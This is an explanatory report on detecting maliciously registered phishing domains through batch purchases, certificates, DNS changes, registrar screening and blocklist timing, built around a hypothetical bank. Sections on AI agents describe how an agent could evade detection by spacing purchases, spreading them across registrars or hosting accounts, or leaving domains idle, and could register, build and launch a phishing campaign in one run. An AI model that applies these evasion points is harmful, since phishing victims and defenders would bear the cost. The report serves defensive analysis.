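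The system found about 19,000 malicious domains a day, more than five times as many as VirusTotal newly flagged. In a two-month follow-up of 1,000 of these predictions, at least five scanners flagged 70.3%, and no scanner flagged 17.7%. An expert then reviewed the remaining domains that still had a working page and found 12 false positives. The published precision of 98.8% therefore assumes that all the domains without a page were malicious. Some may have been legitimate domains that their owners had abandoned.

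This method is less useful when attackers share addresses with a large part of the web. In Mashood and Nabeel's data, Cloudflare's network hosted 587,784 of the attacker-created domains, or 43%. Two addresses each hosted more than 230,000 of them. Cloudflare acts as a reverse proxy, so it receives visitors' requests and passes them to the real server, whose address stays hidden.

A Cloudflare address reveals little about a site because a huge number of legitimate sites share the same addresses. The 200 newest domains at such an address would mostly belong to people unconnected to the site. The results in *MANTIS* are from 2022, so they don't show how well the method works with the concentration that Mashood and Nabeel found in 2026.

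### Bursts of certificates and sudden DNS changes

A shared certificate can be better evidence of common control than a shared address, because one certificate can list many domains and the applicant has to show control of each. Cyber Security News describes a campaign in the summer of 2023 that imitated the US Postal Service and used four certificates for more than 30 domains. A single new certificate covering domains that imitate a bank, a courier and a tax office would be very suspicious.

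However, a certificate that lists unrelated names can be legitimate. A content delivery network, which serves many companies' sites from its own machines, may list several customers' domains on one certificate. A franchise or an advertising agency may do the same for its branches or clients. The postal campaign is one case, so it can't show how often a certificate with several brands belongs to a phisher.

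The evidence is better for bursts of certificates issued to one domain, which AlSabah and colleagues found far more often among phishing domains than among benign ones. Faulty renewal software can also cause these bursts. The signal takes time to appear because a domain needs at least two certificates to show a burst.

Unit 42 combines certificate data with registration records and passive DNS to find stockpiled domains, which criminals buy in bulk and keep for later. In April 2023, its detector flagged a fake puppy seller's site three days after its domain was registered. One scanner on VirusTotal flagged the site two days later, and volunteers who track scams listed it in August.

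Another possible warning is a new mail (MX) record on a parked domain, one that is registered but has no real site. If tarnwickbank-login.com sat idle for two months and then gained an MX record, the owner might be preparing to exchange email with the bank's customers. None of the studies discussed here measured how well this signal distinguishes phishers from honest owners. Many small firms set up email before they have a website, and a domain investor may have just sold the name to a real business.

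Sudden moves between name servers are a better-supported signal. Felegyhazi and colleagues found that 82.2% of the blacklisted domains they studied had used a recently created name server at some point. They didn't publish the figure for innocent domains, and a legitimate company may also move all its domains in one day when it changes hosting providers. The signal worked for them because it combined a young server, a simultaneous move and a known bad domain among those that moved.

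*A Survey on Malicious Domains Detection through DNS Data Analysis* (Zhauniarovich, Khalil and colleagues, 2018) describes how some attackers hide their real server with fast flux, in which a domain rotates through hundreds or thousands of IP addresses. In double flux, the name servers change too. Both methods work best when resolvers discard old answers quickly, so attackers give the DNS records a short time-to-live, which is the number of seconds a resolver may keep an answer.

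A short time-to-live is weak evidence by itself, because content delivery networks also use it to steer visitors between machines. *MANTIS* cites earlier work showing that attackers can easily manipulate this value. A phisher behind Cloudflare may not need fast flux, since Cloudflare's proxy already hides the server.

### Would an agent's purchases stand out?

Nobody has tested these methods on domains that AI agents bought, so this part is reasoning from how the methods work.

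An agent that buys one domain doesn't create a batch, and one that buys several could easily escape Cheadle and colleagues' method. The researchers kept only batches of at least ten domains, and Stripe's default spending limit allows about ten purchases a month. The agent would also have to leave no more than five seconds between purchases. It could easily take longer if it stops to check whether each name is free and decide on the next one, even if it isn't trying to hide. An agent that writes a script to place all the orders would look like any other bulk buyer.

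Spreading purchases out on purpose may also be easier for an agent. Felegyhazi and colleagues argued that using several registrars, or waiting between orders, would make a criminal's work much harder. Waiting takes an agent almost no effort, and filling in another registrar's order form takes little more. The operator would still need an account and a way to pay at each registrar, which may be the larger obstacle.

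An agent can leave a domain idle until it no longer counts as newly registered. A detector of newly observed domains, like the one Unit 42 built for this purpose, can still catch the domain, but it leaves defenders less time before the first victim.

An agent that spaces out its purchases might still put all the sites on one server. *MANTIS* describes a campaign that imitated Apple and added new domains over a long period. The attackers registered map-findmy.app on 2 October 2022 and didn't use it until 13 November, but its IP address connected it to the others. An agent could avoid this link by using a separate hosting account for each site or putting them all behind a proxy.

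AI agents that buy domains for legitimate businesses could make the batch method less reliable. If thousands of small businesses use agents that buy through the same service, many of their domains will share a registrar and name servers, and many purchases will occur within five seconds of another business's. Cheadle and colleagues already suspect a similar problem with resellers, companies that sell domains on a registrar's behalf. A reseller that holds orders and submits them together can make unrelated customers look like one buyer.

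## What do registrars and registries do with these signals?

A registrar or registry can stop a phishing site earlier than anyone else, because it handles the order before the domain works. A few registries screen orders and hold back suspicious domains, but most registrars seem to complete the sale. *INFERMAL* tested 31 registrars by adding names such as facebook-login-page to their shopping carts, and only two refused.

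### How many new domains are malicious?

The value of screening depends partly on how many orders are malicious. Interisle (2026), a consulting firm that studies cybercrime, tried to count them in *Malicious Registrations in the Domain Name Market*. Customers registered 84,961,989 domains under generic endings in 2025. By 18 May 2026, 8,496,811 of them (10%) had appeared on blocklists. Interisle judged that attackers had bought about 98% of those themselves and had broken into the rest.

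The blocklists cover malware, spam, investment scams and fake shops as well as phishing, so 10% is a base rate for abuse in general. The rate for phishing alone is much lower. In ICANN's study of batches, described earlier, between 1% and 2% of new domains appeared on phishing blocklists.

Interisle also projects that criminals may have bought 20% of the year's new domains. It gets there in two steps:

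1. Some domains reach a blocklist late, partly because criminals leave them idle first. Interisle adds 2% of all new domains for listings during the rest of 2026, which brings the total to about 10.1 million.
2. Blocklists miss some domains altogether. ICANN's researchers found roughly two unlisted neighbours in the same batches for every three listed domains, so Interisle adds another two-thirds: 10.1 million × 5/3 = 16.8 million.

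The first step is cautious because 2% of the 2025 registrations is 1.7 million domains, fewer than the 2.32 million that blocklists added between June and December 2025 from the previous year's registrations.

The second step is weaker. Blocklists confirmed only 8% of those neighbours during ICANN's study, and if more were listed later, Interisle has counted them twice. Interisle's own case studies also suggest a lower figure. In three small domain endings, it searched for unlisted domains that matched listed ones in registrar, timing, hosting and naming pattern, and found 38%, 41% and 63% more. Those rates would put the total at 16–19% of new domains.

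Blocklists miss many malicious domains, though. The FBI published more than 332,000 domains that it linked to FUNNULL, a hosting service for investment scams and other crime. Only 56.6% of them ever appeared on the blocklists that Interisle monitors.

Other counts give very different results. Spamhaus, whose blocklist Interisle uses, reports 46.9 million new domains and 2.15 million malicious or suspicious ones between October 2025 and March 2026, a ratio of 4.6% (*Domain Reputation Update*, 2026). But Interisle gave each domain at least four months to appear on a blocklist, while Spamhaus compared registrations and detections from the same six months, so a domain registered in late March had only days to be detected. Spamhaus also included domains with country endings. Interisle cites a much higher figure from the security company Infoblox, which classed 25% of the domains it first observed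 in 2025 as malicious or suspicious.

Counts of phishing domains can differ tenfold depending on the sources used. For November 2025, Interisle counted 299,369 phishing domains, while the NetBeacon Institute counted 28,076. Interisle attributes the gap to NetBeacon's use of fewer sources. A registrar and its critics can therefore both cite real measurements and still disagree about the size of the problem. Spamhaus and SURBL, whose lists supply most of Interisle's data, also helped sponsor its study, though Interisle says sponsors did not influence the findings.

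### Where the bad orders go

Five registrars sold half of the blocklisted domains, but they also sold 39% of all new generic domains. Blocklisting rates vary much more among registrars. The table shows those five and NiceNIC, a small registrar with the highest rate in Interisle's ranking.

| Registrar | New domains in 2025 | Share blocklisted as malicious |
|---|---|---|
| GoDaddy | 12.4 million | 4.7% |
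| NameCheap | 10.2 million | 8.0% |
| Dynadot | 4.9 million | 21.0% |
| NameSilo | 3.0 million | 20.5% |
| Gname | 2.5 million | 40.2% |
| NiceNIC | 0.2 million | 87.6% |

Phishing alone shows a similar pattern. The Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity in Domain Registrars* (2026) lists 272,696 phishing domains at NiceNIC over a year, more than the 237,724 domains the registrar had under management. The yearly count can be higher because it includes domains that have since disappeared. GoDaddy had 70,562 phishing domains, with 64 million domains under management.

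Tarnwick Bank could use these rates to decide which lookalikes to check first. It could also use the domain ending, since blocklists flagged 35% of new .top domains as malicious, compared with 4.9% of new .com domains.

### Scoring an order

*PREDATOR* (Hao, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2016) described a classifier that scores a domain at registration, without needing a web page, a certificate or any DNS traffic. According to CircleID's *New Technique Detects and Eliminates Abusive Domains at Time of Registration* (2016), the reasoning is that criminals need many domains to make money and to keep moving from one to the next, so their purchases look different from an ordinary customer's.

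PREDATOR looks for 22 features. TheDomains' *2 Universities Develop PREDATOR To Find Malicious Domains As Early As Registration* (2016) gives four examples: hundreds of names bought together, variations on one name, random-looking names, and names with digits.

Hao and colleagues tested the classifier on five months of registration logs, covering 12.8 million .com and .net domains. It caught 70% of the malicious domains and wrongly flagged 0.35% of the others. The logs contained about 84,000 new domains a day. If 5% were malicious, which is close to Interisle's rate for .com, a day's results would look like this:

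- Malicious domains flagged: 70% of 4,200 = 2,940
- Innocent domains flagged: 0.35% of 79,800 = 279
- Share of flags that are right: 2,940 / 3,219 = about 91%

That is far better than the name detectors discussed earlier achieved on live certificates, partly because PREDATOR looks for every kind of abuse, which is much more common than phishing alone.

The test used past records, so no orders were refused and criminals had no reason to adapt. The method also depends heavily on bulk buying, so it would have little evidence for judging an order for tarnwickbank-login.com alone.

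### Holding a domain back

EURid, the registry for .eu, screens registrations. This work began with a study of 14 months of registrations, *Exploring the Ecosystem of Malicious Domain Registrations in the .eu TLD* (2017), which used the buyers' details to link at least 80% of the malicious domains to 20 campaigns. Those details were often false but still useful. *INFERMAL* reports that some buyers gave a street address that didn't exist in the country they named.

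*Premadoma* (2021) describes the system that came out of this research. The system looks for services that criminals use to buy domains in bulk, and for buyers' details that resemble those on earlier malicious registrations. Outsiders can't compare buyers' details this way because they can seldom see them.

*Detecting and preventing domain name abuse in .eu* (Desmet and Van Wesemael, 2019) describes delayed delegation, in which the registry accepts a suspicious registration but doesn't yet publish the domain in the DNS. If a phisher ordered tarnwickbank-login.eu and the system flagged it, the name wouldn't resolve and nobody could visit the site. A certificate authority couldn't check who controlled the domain, so it couldn't issue a certificate, and Tarnwick Bank would find nothing in the CT logs. An innocent buyer would keep the domain and lose only some time, as long as the registry cleared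 the order quickly.

Acting this early makes sense because many malicious domains are used immediately. *PREMADOMA*, by Spooren, Vissers and colleagues, cites an earlier study of spammers in which 60% of the domains were active for only one day after registration.

EURid (2019) launched the system in December 2019, and EURid (2025) was still promoting its name checks and delayed delegation six years later. *Premadoma* reports that malicious registrations under .eu fell after deployment, but some of the criminals may have moved to other domain endings. Spammers did so when the Chinese registry raised its minimum price from about 15 cents to $10 and tightened its requirements for buyers, according to research that *INFERMAL* cites. *Premadoma* also identifies three ways to evade the system. *INFERMAL* attributes one such method, spreading purchases over several days with pauses between them,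 to Spooren and colleagues.

The Dutch registry also screens orders using a system called RegCheck. *INFERMAL* reports that the Dutch, Belgian and .eu registries use machine learning to flag suspicious names before they enter the zone file.

Spamhaus's figures allow a rough comparison from outside, but they can't be used to measure the effect of screening because prices, rules and customers also differ between domain endings. Between October 2025 and March 2026, its malicious or suspicious detections equalled 0.6% of new domains under .nl, 2.4% under .eu and 3.5% under .com. The lower figures for .nl and .eu look encouraging for screening, but the figure for Germany's .de was 1.2%, half that of .eu. Detections under .eu had also more than doubled since the previous six months, mostly because of spam.

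### What happens at the checkout

Registrars could check names as well, since a customer types the name before paying. For *INFERMAL*, the researchers tried to buy facebook-login-page, office365-my-account and a random string of 20 characters, but stopped at the payment page to avoid infringing anyone's trademark.

Two registrars blocked the names that contained brands. At one of them, an older account could still add the same names to its cart, so the registrar may trust established customers more. No registrar questioned the random string. One registrar's automatically generated suggestion described facebook-login-page.company as suitable for "a secure and official login page for Facebook users."

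Checks on the buyer were more common but mostly light. Of the 31 registrars, 26 sent a confirmation email and only six checked that the phone number worked. An agent with access to a mailbox could click the link in that email without a person's help.

### Which practices go with more phishing?

*INFERMAL* mainly investigated why phishers prefer some registrars and domain endings. The researchers collected 73 features of the registrars, including prices, free extras, payment methods, checks on buyers, and how long phishing domains stayed up. They matched these features to 14,474 domains that phishers had registered at 31 registrars and that blocklists reported from August 2023 to January 2024.

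Their first model predicts the number of phishing domains for each combination of registrar and ending, such as .top domains sold by NameSilo. It uses 14 features, some of which combine several of the original 73:

log(expected number) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₁₄x₁₄

Each x is a feature and each b is its estimated effect. The model predicts a logarithm, so an effect of b multiplies the expected number of phishing domains by e^b. The value of b is 1.60 for access to an API, which lets software open accounts or register domains. Since e^1.60 is about 5, sellers that offer an API have about five times as many phishing domains as otherwise similar sellers.

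| Practice | Associated change in phishing domains |
|---|---|
| API for opening accounts or registering domains | +401% |
| Free web hosting | +88% |
| Each dollar of discount | +49% |
| Accepting cryptocurrency | +30% |
| Each dollar off the price | +6.6% |
| Restrictions on who can register | −63% |
| Checking email or phone before the sale | −70% |
| Accepting bank transfers | −74% |
| Free certificates | −81% |

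The 49% figure is often misapplied. The summary of *INFERMAL* links 49% more phishing to any reduction in registration fees, and Interisle repeats this. The detailed results link that increase to advertised discounts, and link a price one dollar lower to only 6.6% more phishing.

These are correlations, so they can't show what would happen if a registrar changed a practice. For example, a free certificate makes a phishing site cheaper to set up, so it's hard to see why offering one would prevent four-fifths of phishing registrations. More likely, the registrars that offer them differ from the others in some way the model doesn't capture.

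The 14 features don't include how many domains each registrar sells. If large registrars are more likely to offer an API, some of the 401% may reflect their size rather than the API.

A second model deals with this partly by comparing the phishing domains with about 15,400 benign ones, sampled according to each registrar's market share. It identified only two practices that affected the odds that a domain was malicious. A $10 discount raised those odds by about 14%, and restrictions on who can register lowered them by 19%. These effects are much smaller than those in the first model. An API may attract phishers, but *INFERMAL* doesn't establish that it attracts them more than it attracts honest customers.

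The finding on restrictions has more support. *Cybercrime After the Sunrise* (Korczyński, Wullink and colleagues, 2018) also found less abuse under new domain endings with stricter registration policies, though that evidence is correlational too.

A recent change at GoDaddy could provide a better test. By June 2024, it had limited the API that checks whether a name is available to customers with at least 50 domains or a paid membership. Researchers could compare phishing registrations there before and after the change with those at registrars that made no change. *INFERMAL* did not yet include results from the change. The rule would stop a new account's agent from using that API, whether the operator was a phisher or a legitimate customer.

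### What contracts and law require

ICANN's contracts cover registries and registrars that sell generic domain endings. Since the contracts were amended in April 2024, a registrar with actionable evidence that a customer is using a domain for phishing, malware or a botnet has had to act promptly to stop or disrupt the abuse. According to *INFERMAL*, registrars already had to respond to complaints, but the earlier contracts didn't clearly define how or how fast.

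A registrar's contract with ICANN requires it to act only once there is evidence of abuse. An order for tarnwickbank-login.com is suspicious, but the buyer hasn't yet done anything with the domain, so a registrar can probably sell it without breaching the contract. ICANN has no such contracts with the registries of country-code domains, which follow local law and their own rules.

Interisle's case studies suggest that many malicious domains survive even after they appear on a blocklist. Of 76,892 blocklisted .loan domains, only 7.2% left the zone file before their first year was up, compared with 16.3% for .pink. Interisle chose these two endings because they had grown unusually fast. Many of the domains belonged to FUNNULL, whose investment scams and gambling sites don't all fall under ICANN's definition of abuse. But .pink also contained 442 domains with names beginning "teleg", which phishers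 used to target Telegram users. After several months, only 34 had been suspended.

Interisle adds that registrars had suspended none of the unlisted domains it linked to the listed ones. That finding is weaker than it looks because the sample couldn't include any domain that a registrar had suspended before July. Interisle found the domains in zone files from July and September 2025, and a suspended domain disappears from the zone file.

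ICANN is considering a rule that would require a registrar that confirmed one malicious domain to investigate others with the same buyer, account or infrastructure. According to Spamhaus, ICANN's policy body for generic domain endings announced work on these "associated domain checks" in January 2026. In June, Interisle still described the rule as under consideration.

Such a rule could work well against a phisher who keeps to one account. After a report about tarnwickbank-login.com, the registrar would find payee-verify-centre.com among the buyer's other orders, even if the phisher had bought it a week later. The rule would be less effective against an agent that used a different registrar for each domain, because each registrar sees only its own accounts.

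Spamhaus supports the proposal and says most leading registrars already make these checks. It expects difficulties with resellers, because the registrar is responsible for the domain but may know very little about the reseller's customer. Registrars would also need a workable definition of "associated" and a way to prove to ICANN that they had checked.

According to *INFERMAL*, a recent European directive requires verification of at least one of a buyer's contact methods, such as an email address or phone number. ICANN's own rule allows 15 days after registration for verification, and many phishing campaigns are over by then. Criminals can pass even an immediate check with a disposable email address or temporary phone number. The .eu approach of comparing a buyer's details with earlier malicious orders is harder to defeat, since a working address can still match a known pattern.

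### Why registrars don't do more

Registrars make so little on a domain sale that ten minutes of staff time spent checking it could easily cost more. Verisign charges registrars $10.26 for a .com domain, but during a promotion in 2025 some sold them for less than half of that. Registrars accept low margins because they hope to earn money from renewals, hosting and email.

Automatically refusing suspicious registrations would also turn away honest customers. At PREDATOR's error rates, GoDaddy would have flagged about 410,000 malicious domains and 41,000 innocent ones among its 2025 sales. These figures are only illustrative, since the error rates are a decade old and come from a different set of domains.

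Identity checks also affect privacy. A registrar that asks for a passport has to store the data and protect it from theft. Some honest buyers, such as someone setting up a site about abuse by an employer, have good reasons to share as little personal information as possible.

Abuse researchers reply that registrars and registries collect the money from malicious orders while the victims bear the losses, which Interisle calls a classic negative externality. Criminals rarely renew their domains, but they keep buying new ones. Only about one .bond domain in 200 was renewed in 2025, yet .bond grew by 30%. In the last two months of the year, the Japanese registrar GMO sold more than a million .bond domains for about 75 cents each.

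Interisle also argues that many of these customers pay with real money rather than stolen cards. Registrars can get a refund for domains they delete within a few days, so widespread card fraud should lead to many early deletions, and Interisle sees few signs of them. If Interisle is right, checks for stolen cards will miss a large share of malicious buyers. The evidence is indirect, though, and Interisle says the question needs more study.

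A registry can sell cheap domains without attracting heavy abuse. The .xyz ending gained 7.2 million new domains in 2025, and blocklists flagged only 3.8% of them. Interisle couldn't tell how the registry kept the rate that low.

The two sides also disagree about whether stricter checks drive honest customers away. The Internet Society's *Exposing the Roots of Phishing DNS Abuse*, written by one of the *INFERMAL* researchers, says they don't seem to. But the data covers only completed registrations and leaves out customers who gave up at an identity check, so the study can't settle the question. Registrars could settle it by publishing how many orders customers abandon at these checks.

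Delayed delegation addresses several of these objections. The registry scores every order but questions only the buyers it flags, so most customers never have to prove who they are. If GoDaddy did this with PREDATOR's error rates, about one honest customer in 290 would face a delay. Checking the flagged orders would still cost money, and a registrar that paid for it alone might lose customers to competitors that didn't, which is an argument for a rule that applies to all registrars.

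### Rules for purchases by agents

According to Interisle, every registrar of generic domains already forbids illegal use in its terms of service. Those terms would cover an operator whose agent registered a domain for phishing. The protocol from Cloudflare and Stripe adds a login and a default spending limit, but it doesn't require the operator to approve the domain name.

Requiring the account holder to approve purchases of names that contain another company's brand could be inexpensive. In the hypothetical case of the agent earning commission from bank referrals, the operator would get a message that the agent wanted to buy tarnwickbank-offers.com, and an honest operator could stop the purchase. A criminal would approve it, or tell the agent to approve it if the agent had access to the account, but the registrar would at least have a record that it had asked the account holder about the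 name.

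## Do warnings come early enough to protect victims?

Public records can reveal a lookalike domain in time if the phisher leaves it idle for days or weeks, but most warnings come too late if the link goes out within an hour or two. Researchers have measured how long phishing domains take to reach blocklists, but they know much less about how long phishers wait before attacking.

### Four intervals

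Whether a warning protects anyone depends on four intervals:

- Visibility: from registration until the domain appears in a record that a defender reads.
- Flag: from then until a person or program marks the domain as suspicious.
- Action: from the flag until a block or suspension takes effect.
- Wait: from registration until the phisher sends the first lure.

A warning protects every potential victim only if:

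visibility + flag + action < wait

If the sum is slightly longer than the wait, the first people to open the message may lose their passwords, but a block still protects those who open it later.

Suppose a phisher registers tarnwickbank-login.com at 10:00. Its certificate appears in a CT log 45 minutes later, the median delay that Sommese and colleagues found for domains they discovered through the logs. The other delays in this example are invented. Tarnwick Bank's monitor flags the name immediately, and an analyst confirms and reports it at 11:15. Resolvers that use the bank's reports block the domain at 11:30. The registrar suspends it 24 hours after the report.

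| First lure | Resolver block | Suspension |
|---|---|---|
| 11:00 the same day | Too late | Too late |
| 16:00 the same day | In time | Too late |
| Two weeks later | In time | In time |

Defenders can shorten the first three intervals, but the phisher chooses the fourth.

### From registration to blocklist

*Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (Lim, Mok and colleagues, 2025) followed 690,502 phishing domains that blocklists reported between July 2021 and October 2024. Most of the domains came from the blocklist of the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association that pools reports from banks, internet providers and security companies.

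The researchers removed domains that belonged to the million most popular sites, such as blogging platforms. They then counted a domain as maliciously registered if it met any of four tests:

1. The domain or a subdomain contained the name of one of the 1,000 most targeted brands (35.9% of domains).
2. The name was a variation on one of the 200 most targeted brands, such as a misspelling (26.2%).
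3. The name looked random, with no English words in it (28.2%).
4. Someone had registered it in bulk, at the same time and through the same registrar as similar names (7.9%).

The researchers treated the 66.1% of domains that met at least one test as maliciously registered and the rest as compromised. The median time from registration to blocklisting was 16.3 days for maliciously registered domains and 86 days for compromised ones. The researchers could find registration dates for only 76.3% of the domains.

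The tests must have misclassified some domains. A name like payee-verify-centre.com contains English words and no brand name, so unless the phisher bought it in bulk with similar names, it would count as a hacked site. An intruder's subdomain on the bakery's website would count as maliciously registered if it contained a targeted brand's name. The median of 86 days also raises doubt, because hacked businesses have often owned their domains for years. Lim and colleagues checked 1,000 of the maliciously registered domains by hand but don't report a similar check of the compromised group.

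The delay from registration to blocklisting also varied widely by brand. The median was 1.4 days for domains that imitated the US Postal Service, 52.5 days for Facebook and 440.4 days for Microsoft. Lim and colleagues suggest that the postal service may benefit from closer monitoring, or that phishers who imitate it may use simpler tricks. Another possible explanation is that those phishers attack sooner after buying a domain. The delay includes any time the domain lay idle, so a long delay doesn't necessarily mean that the blocklist was slow. The same caution applies to Mashood and Nabeel's median of 60 days from registration to first detection, which covers attacker-created domains and isn't limited to phishing.

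After a blocklist added a phishing domain, the domain stayed in the zone file for another 11.5 days on average, or 23 days for misspellings and similar variations. The phishing page may have gone offline sooner, since a hosting company can delete a page without affecting the domain. Browsers that used the blocklist would also have warned their users.

The share of phishing domains bought in bulk depends heavily on how "bulk" is defined. Infosecurity Magazine cites a 2025 Interisle study in which phishers bought 37% of phishing domains through bulk registration services, nearly five times the 7.9% that Lim and colleagues found. Twenty unrelated names bought through such a service would fail their fourth test, which requires similar names. If the share that a batch detector could recognise is closer to 7.9%, defenders would have to catch most phishing domains in some other way.

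### When victims arrive

Blocklists mostly react to lures that are already circulating, so many victims reach a phishing site before blocklist updates take effect. Lim and colleagues cite earlier work indicating that this share may be 75%.

*Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes Golden Hour, a system built to observe visits to phishing pages directly. According to a summary by PhishingBox, the system recorded more than 4.8 million visits by victims, and the average campaign lasted 21 hours from first to last victim. At least 7.42% of visitors entered their credentials and had their accounts compromised.

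These figures allow a rough estimate of the harm from a late warning. If 1,000 people visit a fake login page and 750 of them arrive before the blocklist is updated, about 56 of those 750 lose their credentials. Blocking every visit after the update would keep about 19 later visitors from losing theirs. This assumes that early and late visitors are equally likely to be fooled.

The median domain in the maliciously registered group took 16.3 days to reach a blocklist, at least 18 times as long as the average campaign. So for many domains, most of the delay was probably either a wait before the campaign or a lag after it had ended. Early warnings could have prevented harm in the first case, but in the second, victims had already visited the site by the time the domain was blocklisted. The published figures don't distinguish between the two.

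The 21 hours start with the campaign, so they don't include the wait between registration and attack. The closest figure for that wait comes from a 2011 study by Hao, Feamster and Pandrangi, which Lim and colleagues cite. It found that 55% of malicious domains were first detected in a spam campaign more than a day after registration. The other 45% were in use within about a day, which would often leave time for a fast block but seldom for a suspension. The study is old and covers spam in general, so the wait for phishing domains today may be longer or shorter.

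### How quickly new domains died in 2018

Blocklists can act much faster than 16.3 days. Foremski and Vixie (2018), in *The modality of mortality in domain names*, followed 23.8 million newly observed domains for a week each, checking each one 20 times at the registry, at its own name server and on three blocklists. They counted a domain as dead once the registry or name server reported that it didn't exist or a blocklist added it.

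Within a week, 9.3% of the domains had died, half of them in the first four hours and 16 minutes. The first cause was blocklisting for 6.7% of all the new domains, and this mostly happened in under an hour. For another 2.5%, it was removal from the registry's records, which took a median of 76 hours.

The four-hour median applies only to the newly observed domains that died during the week, and more than 90% survived it. But Sommese and colleagues cite a 2018 report, apparently on the same research, as finding that most newly observed domains become inactive after four hours.

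The large difference from the later study is partly due to when timing began. Foremski and Vixie started timing when their sensors first detected a lookup of the domain, so they didn't count any idle time before that. They also stopped after seven days, which excluded slow detections. Their blocklists covered domains used for spam and other abuse, while most of the later study's data came from reports of phishing pages.

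### Fast attacks and idle domains

If a phisher uses a domain within an hour of buying it, only the registrar and registry can be sure of seeing it in time. A certificate transparency (CT) monitor might also catch it, but only if the certificate appears quickly and software blocks the domain without waiting for an analyst. The daily zone file will probably come out too late.

A one-day wait before the attack gives the CT monitor time to find the domain, if it has a certificate, and gives an analyst time to look at it. A bank that relies on the zone file might get the name an hour before the attack or several hours after it, depending on when the registry publishes its next copy.

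If the phisher waits several weeks to use the domain, defenders may lose track of it. An analyst who sees an empty page on the first day may close the case, and a filter for newly registered domains may stop applying after 30 days. Tarnwick Bank would have to keep checking tarnwickbank-login.com for a certificate, a mail record or a login page. A passive DNS feed could alert the bank at the first lookup, though that may be too late.

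Watching only for a web page would miss domains bought for email fraud. CircleID's *Fake Domains, Real Damage* reports that in 2025, 40% of the studied domains that used large companies' names but belonged to someone else had MX records, which are used to receive email. Many of the owners may be honest, but a fraudster could pose as a supplier entirely by email, without building a site.

AI agents could shorten or lengthen the wait between registering a domain and using it for phishing. An agent that buys the domain, builds the page and sends the messages in one run might finish before a CT monitor reads the certificate. An agent could also leave the domain idle until the impersonated bank stops watching it. Both possibilities are inferences, since nobody has published measurements of how long agents wait.

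### Taking down a domain before it has a page

In March 2026, the security company Netcraft launched a service that tries to remove phishing domains before anyone has put a page on them. The service depends on a delay between registration and campaign, and Netcraft (2026) says that attackers often register domains days, weeks or months ahead.

A registrar usually wants proof before it removes a domain, and an empty domain offers no fake login page to photograph. Netcraft's *Preemptive Domain Disruption* describes the other evidence that the company collects:

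- links to servers and domains that criminals already use
- mail settings associated with fraud
- technical traces of a known phishing kit, a ready-made set of files for building a phishing site

When several of these signs occur together, Netcraft reports the domain to its registrar or hosting company. Otherwise it keeps watching the domain. Netcraft spent nine months working out with these companies what evidence they would accept, and it acknowledges that they are wary of false alarms.

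Netcraft says it took down more than 21,000 domains for one large customer in three months, or about 230 a day. It also says about 90% of the domains it reported were down within 24 hours. These are a vendor's claims about a product it was launching. The 24 hours presumably start when Netcraft reports a domain, so they exclude the time it needed to find the domain and collect evidence. The announcements include no false-positive rate.

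An outsider would struggle to estimate that rate. If a domain is removed before it hosts a page, its later use can't confirm the accusation. A criminal is unlikely to complain, and an innocent buyer who plans to use the domain next year may not notice the removal for months. Netcraft could instead test its method on old registrations by scoring each domain on the evidence available in its first few days and then counting how many went on to host phishing. A fair test would need registrations from a period before Netcraft began removing such domains.

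Netcraft claims a median takedown time of 33 minutes for phishing sites that are already live. Lim and colleagues found a much longer average of 11.5 days, but they measured when domains left the zone file, while Netcraft's figure may include cases in which a host removed only the page. The slowest cases also raise an average more than they raise a median.

In April 2026, Luke Wood of Netcraft told an ICANN working group that the company had reported 261,995 confirmed phishing domains to registrars and registries during 2025 and that only 0.34% of them, about 890, were outstanding. Wood's total excluded invalid reports, so it is little help in judging Netcraft's accuracy. Lisse (2026) replied by asking how one registrar's own count of true and false reports compared with Netcraft's, which would be a much better test.

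Netcraft also sends its early warnings to DNS operators and email reputation systems, which can block a domain while the registrar is still considering the report. It plans to share the domains through APWG, in a new category for names that criminals haven't yet used. Other APWG members could then check some of Netcraft's judgments.

### Ten names flagged before registration

EfficientIP, another security company, says it flagged ten domains more than three weeks before anyone registered them. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company found the names in its customers' DNS traffic on 9 June 2026 and added them to its threat feed. Someone later registered all ten, and on 2 July they began pointing to working servers. They led visitors to a fake AliExpress site.

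A domain name can appear in DNS traffic before anyone registers it, because a resolver can receive a query for any name and answer that the domain doesn't exist. EfficientIP found these ten names with software that looks for the output of a domain generation algorithm, a program that produces long lists of random-looking domains. Each name had one digit and five lowercase letters, followed by .cyou. EfficientIP concedes that this pattern doesn't prove a program generated them.

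EfficientIP is unlikely to have matched ten names by luck. If the digit always comes first, there are 10 × 26⁵ names of this form, or about 119 million. Even if the company had flagged a million of them at random, each name would have had less than a 1% chance of being on its list, and ten matches would be extremely unlikely. But the article doesn't include who was looking the names up in June, or how many similar names EfficientIP flagged that nobody ever registered. Without that count, nobody can calculate how often such a warning is right.

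The warning also covered only the ten entry domains, which passed visitors through a tracking system to the fake site on another domain. That domain used a zero in place of the "o" in "shop", and the site promoted a browser extension. One security service had tagged the site as phishing on 22 May, almost six weeks before the ten domains went live. Blocking the site would have protected people whichever link they clicked, whereas the operator could replace a blocked entry domain without rebuilding anything.

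The final site was evidently still working when the new domains began sending visitors to it. By then it had been seen and flagged, but too few of the companies that could have blocked or removed it had done so. EfficientIP told Infosecurity Magazine that users of eight telecom operators had reached the site, but couldn't say how many people that was. SC Media's *Researchers identify AliExpress-themed phishing campaign using disposable domains* notes that the research reported no specific victims or losses.

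Tarnwick Bank's name monitor wouldn't have flagged entry domains like these, because a random string doesn't resemble any brand. A company that used EfficientIP's feed could have blocked these domains for its own staff from the first visit.

### Blocking, holding and suspending

The right response to a warning depends on how certain the warning is and how fast the response works. A browser or resolver can block access to a domain without removing it. A registry can hold back a new domain before it starts working, as EURid does, and a registrar could do the same by delaying the order. Suspension removes a working domain from the DNS.

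| Response | Speed | Who is protected | Harm if the owner is innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser or resolver block | Mostly under an hour for early blocklistings in 2018 | Only people whose browser or resolver uses the warning | Some visitors can't reach the site |
| Hold on a new order | Before the domain works | Everyone | The launch is delayed |
| Suspension | Median of 76 hours for early removals in 2018, but Netcraft claims under 24 hours for most of its reports | Everyone, once resolvers drop their stored answers | The site and its email stop working |

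A hold protects everyone and causes an honest buyer little inconvenience, but the registrar or registry has to recognise the suspicious order before the domain enters the DNS.

Suspending the bakery's domain would take down the phishing page on its hacked website, but it would also stop the bakery's online orders and email. The hosting company can remove only the phishing page. For tarnwickbank-login.com, suspending the domain is better, because the phisher could otherwise move the page to another host.

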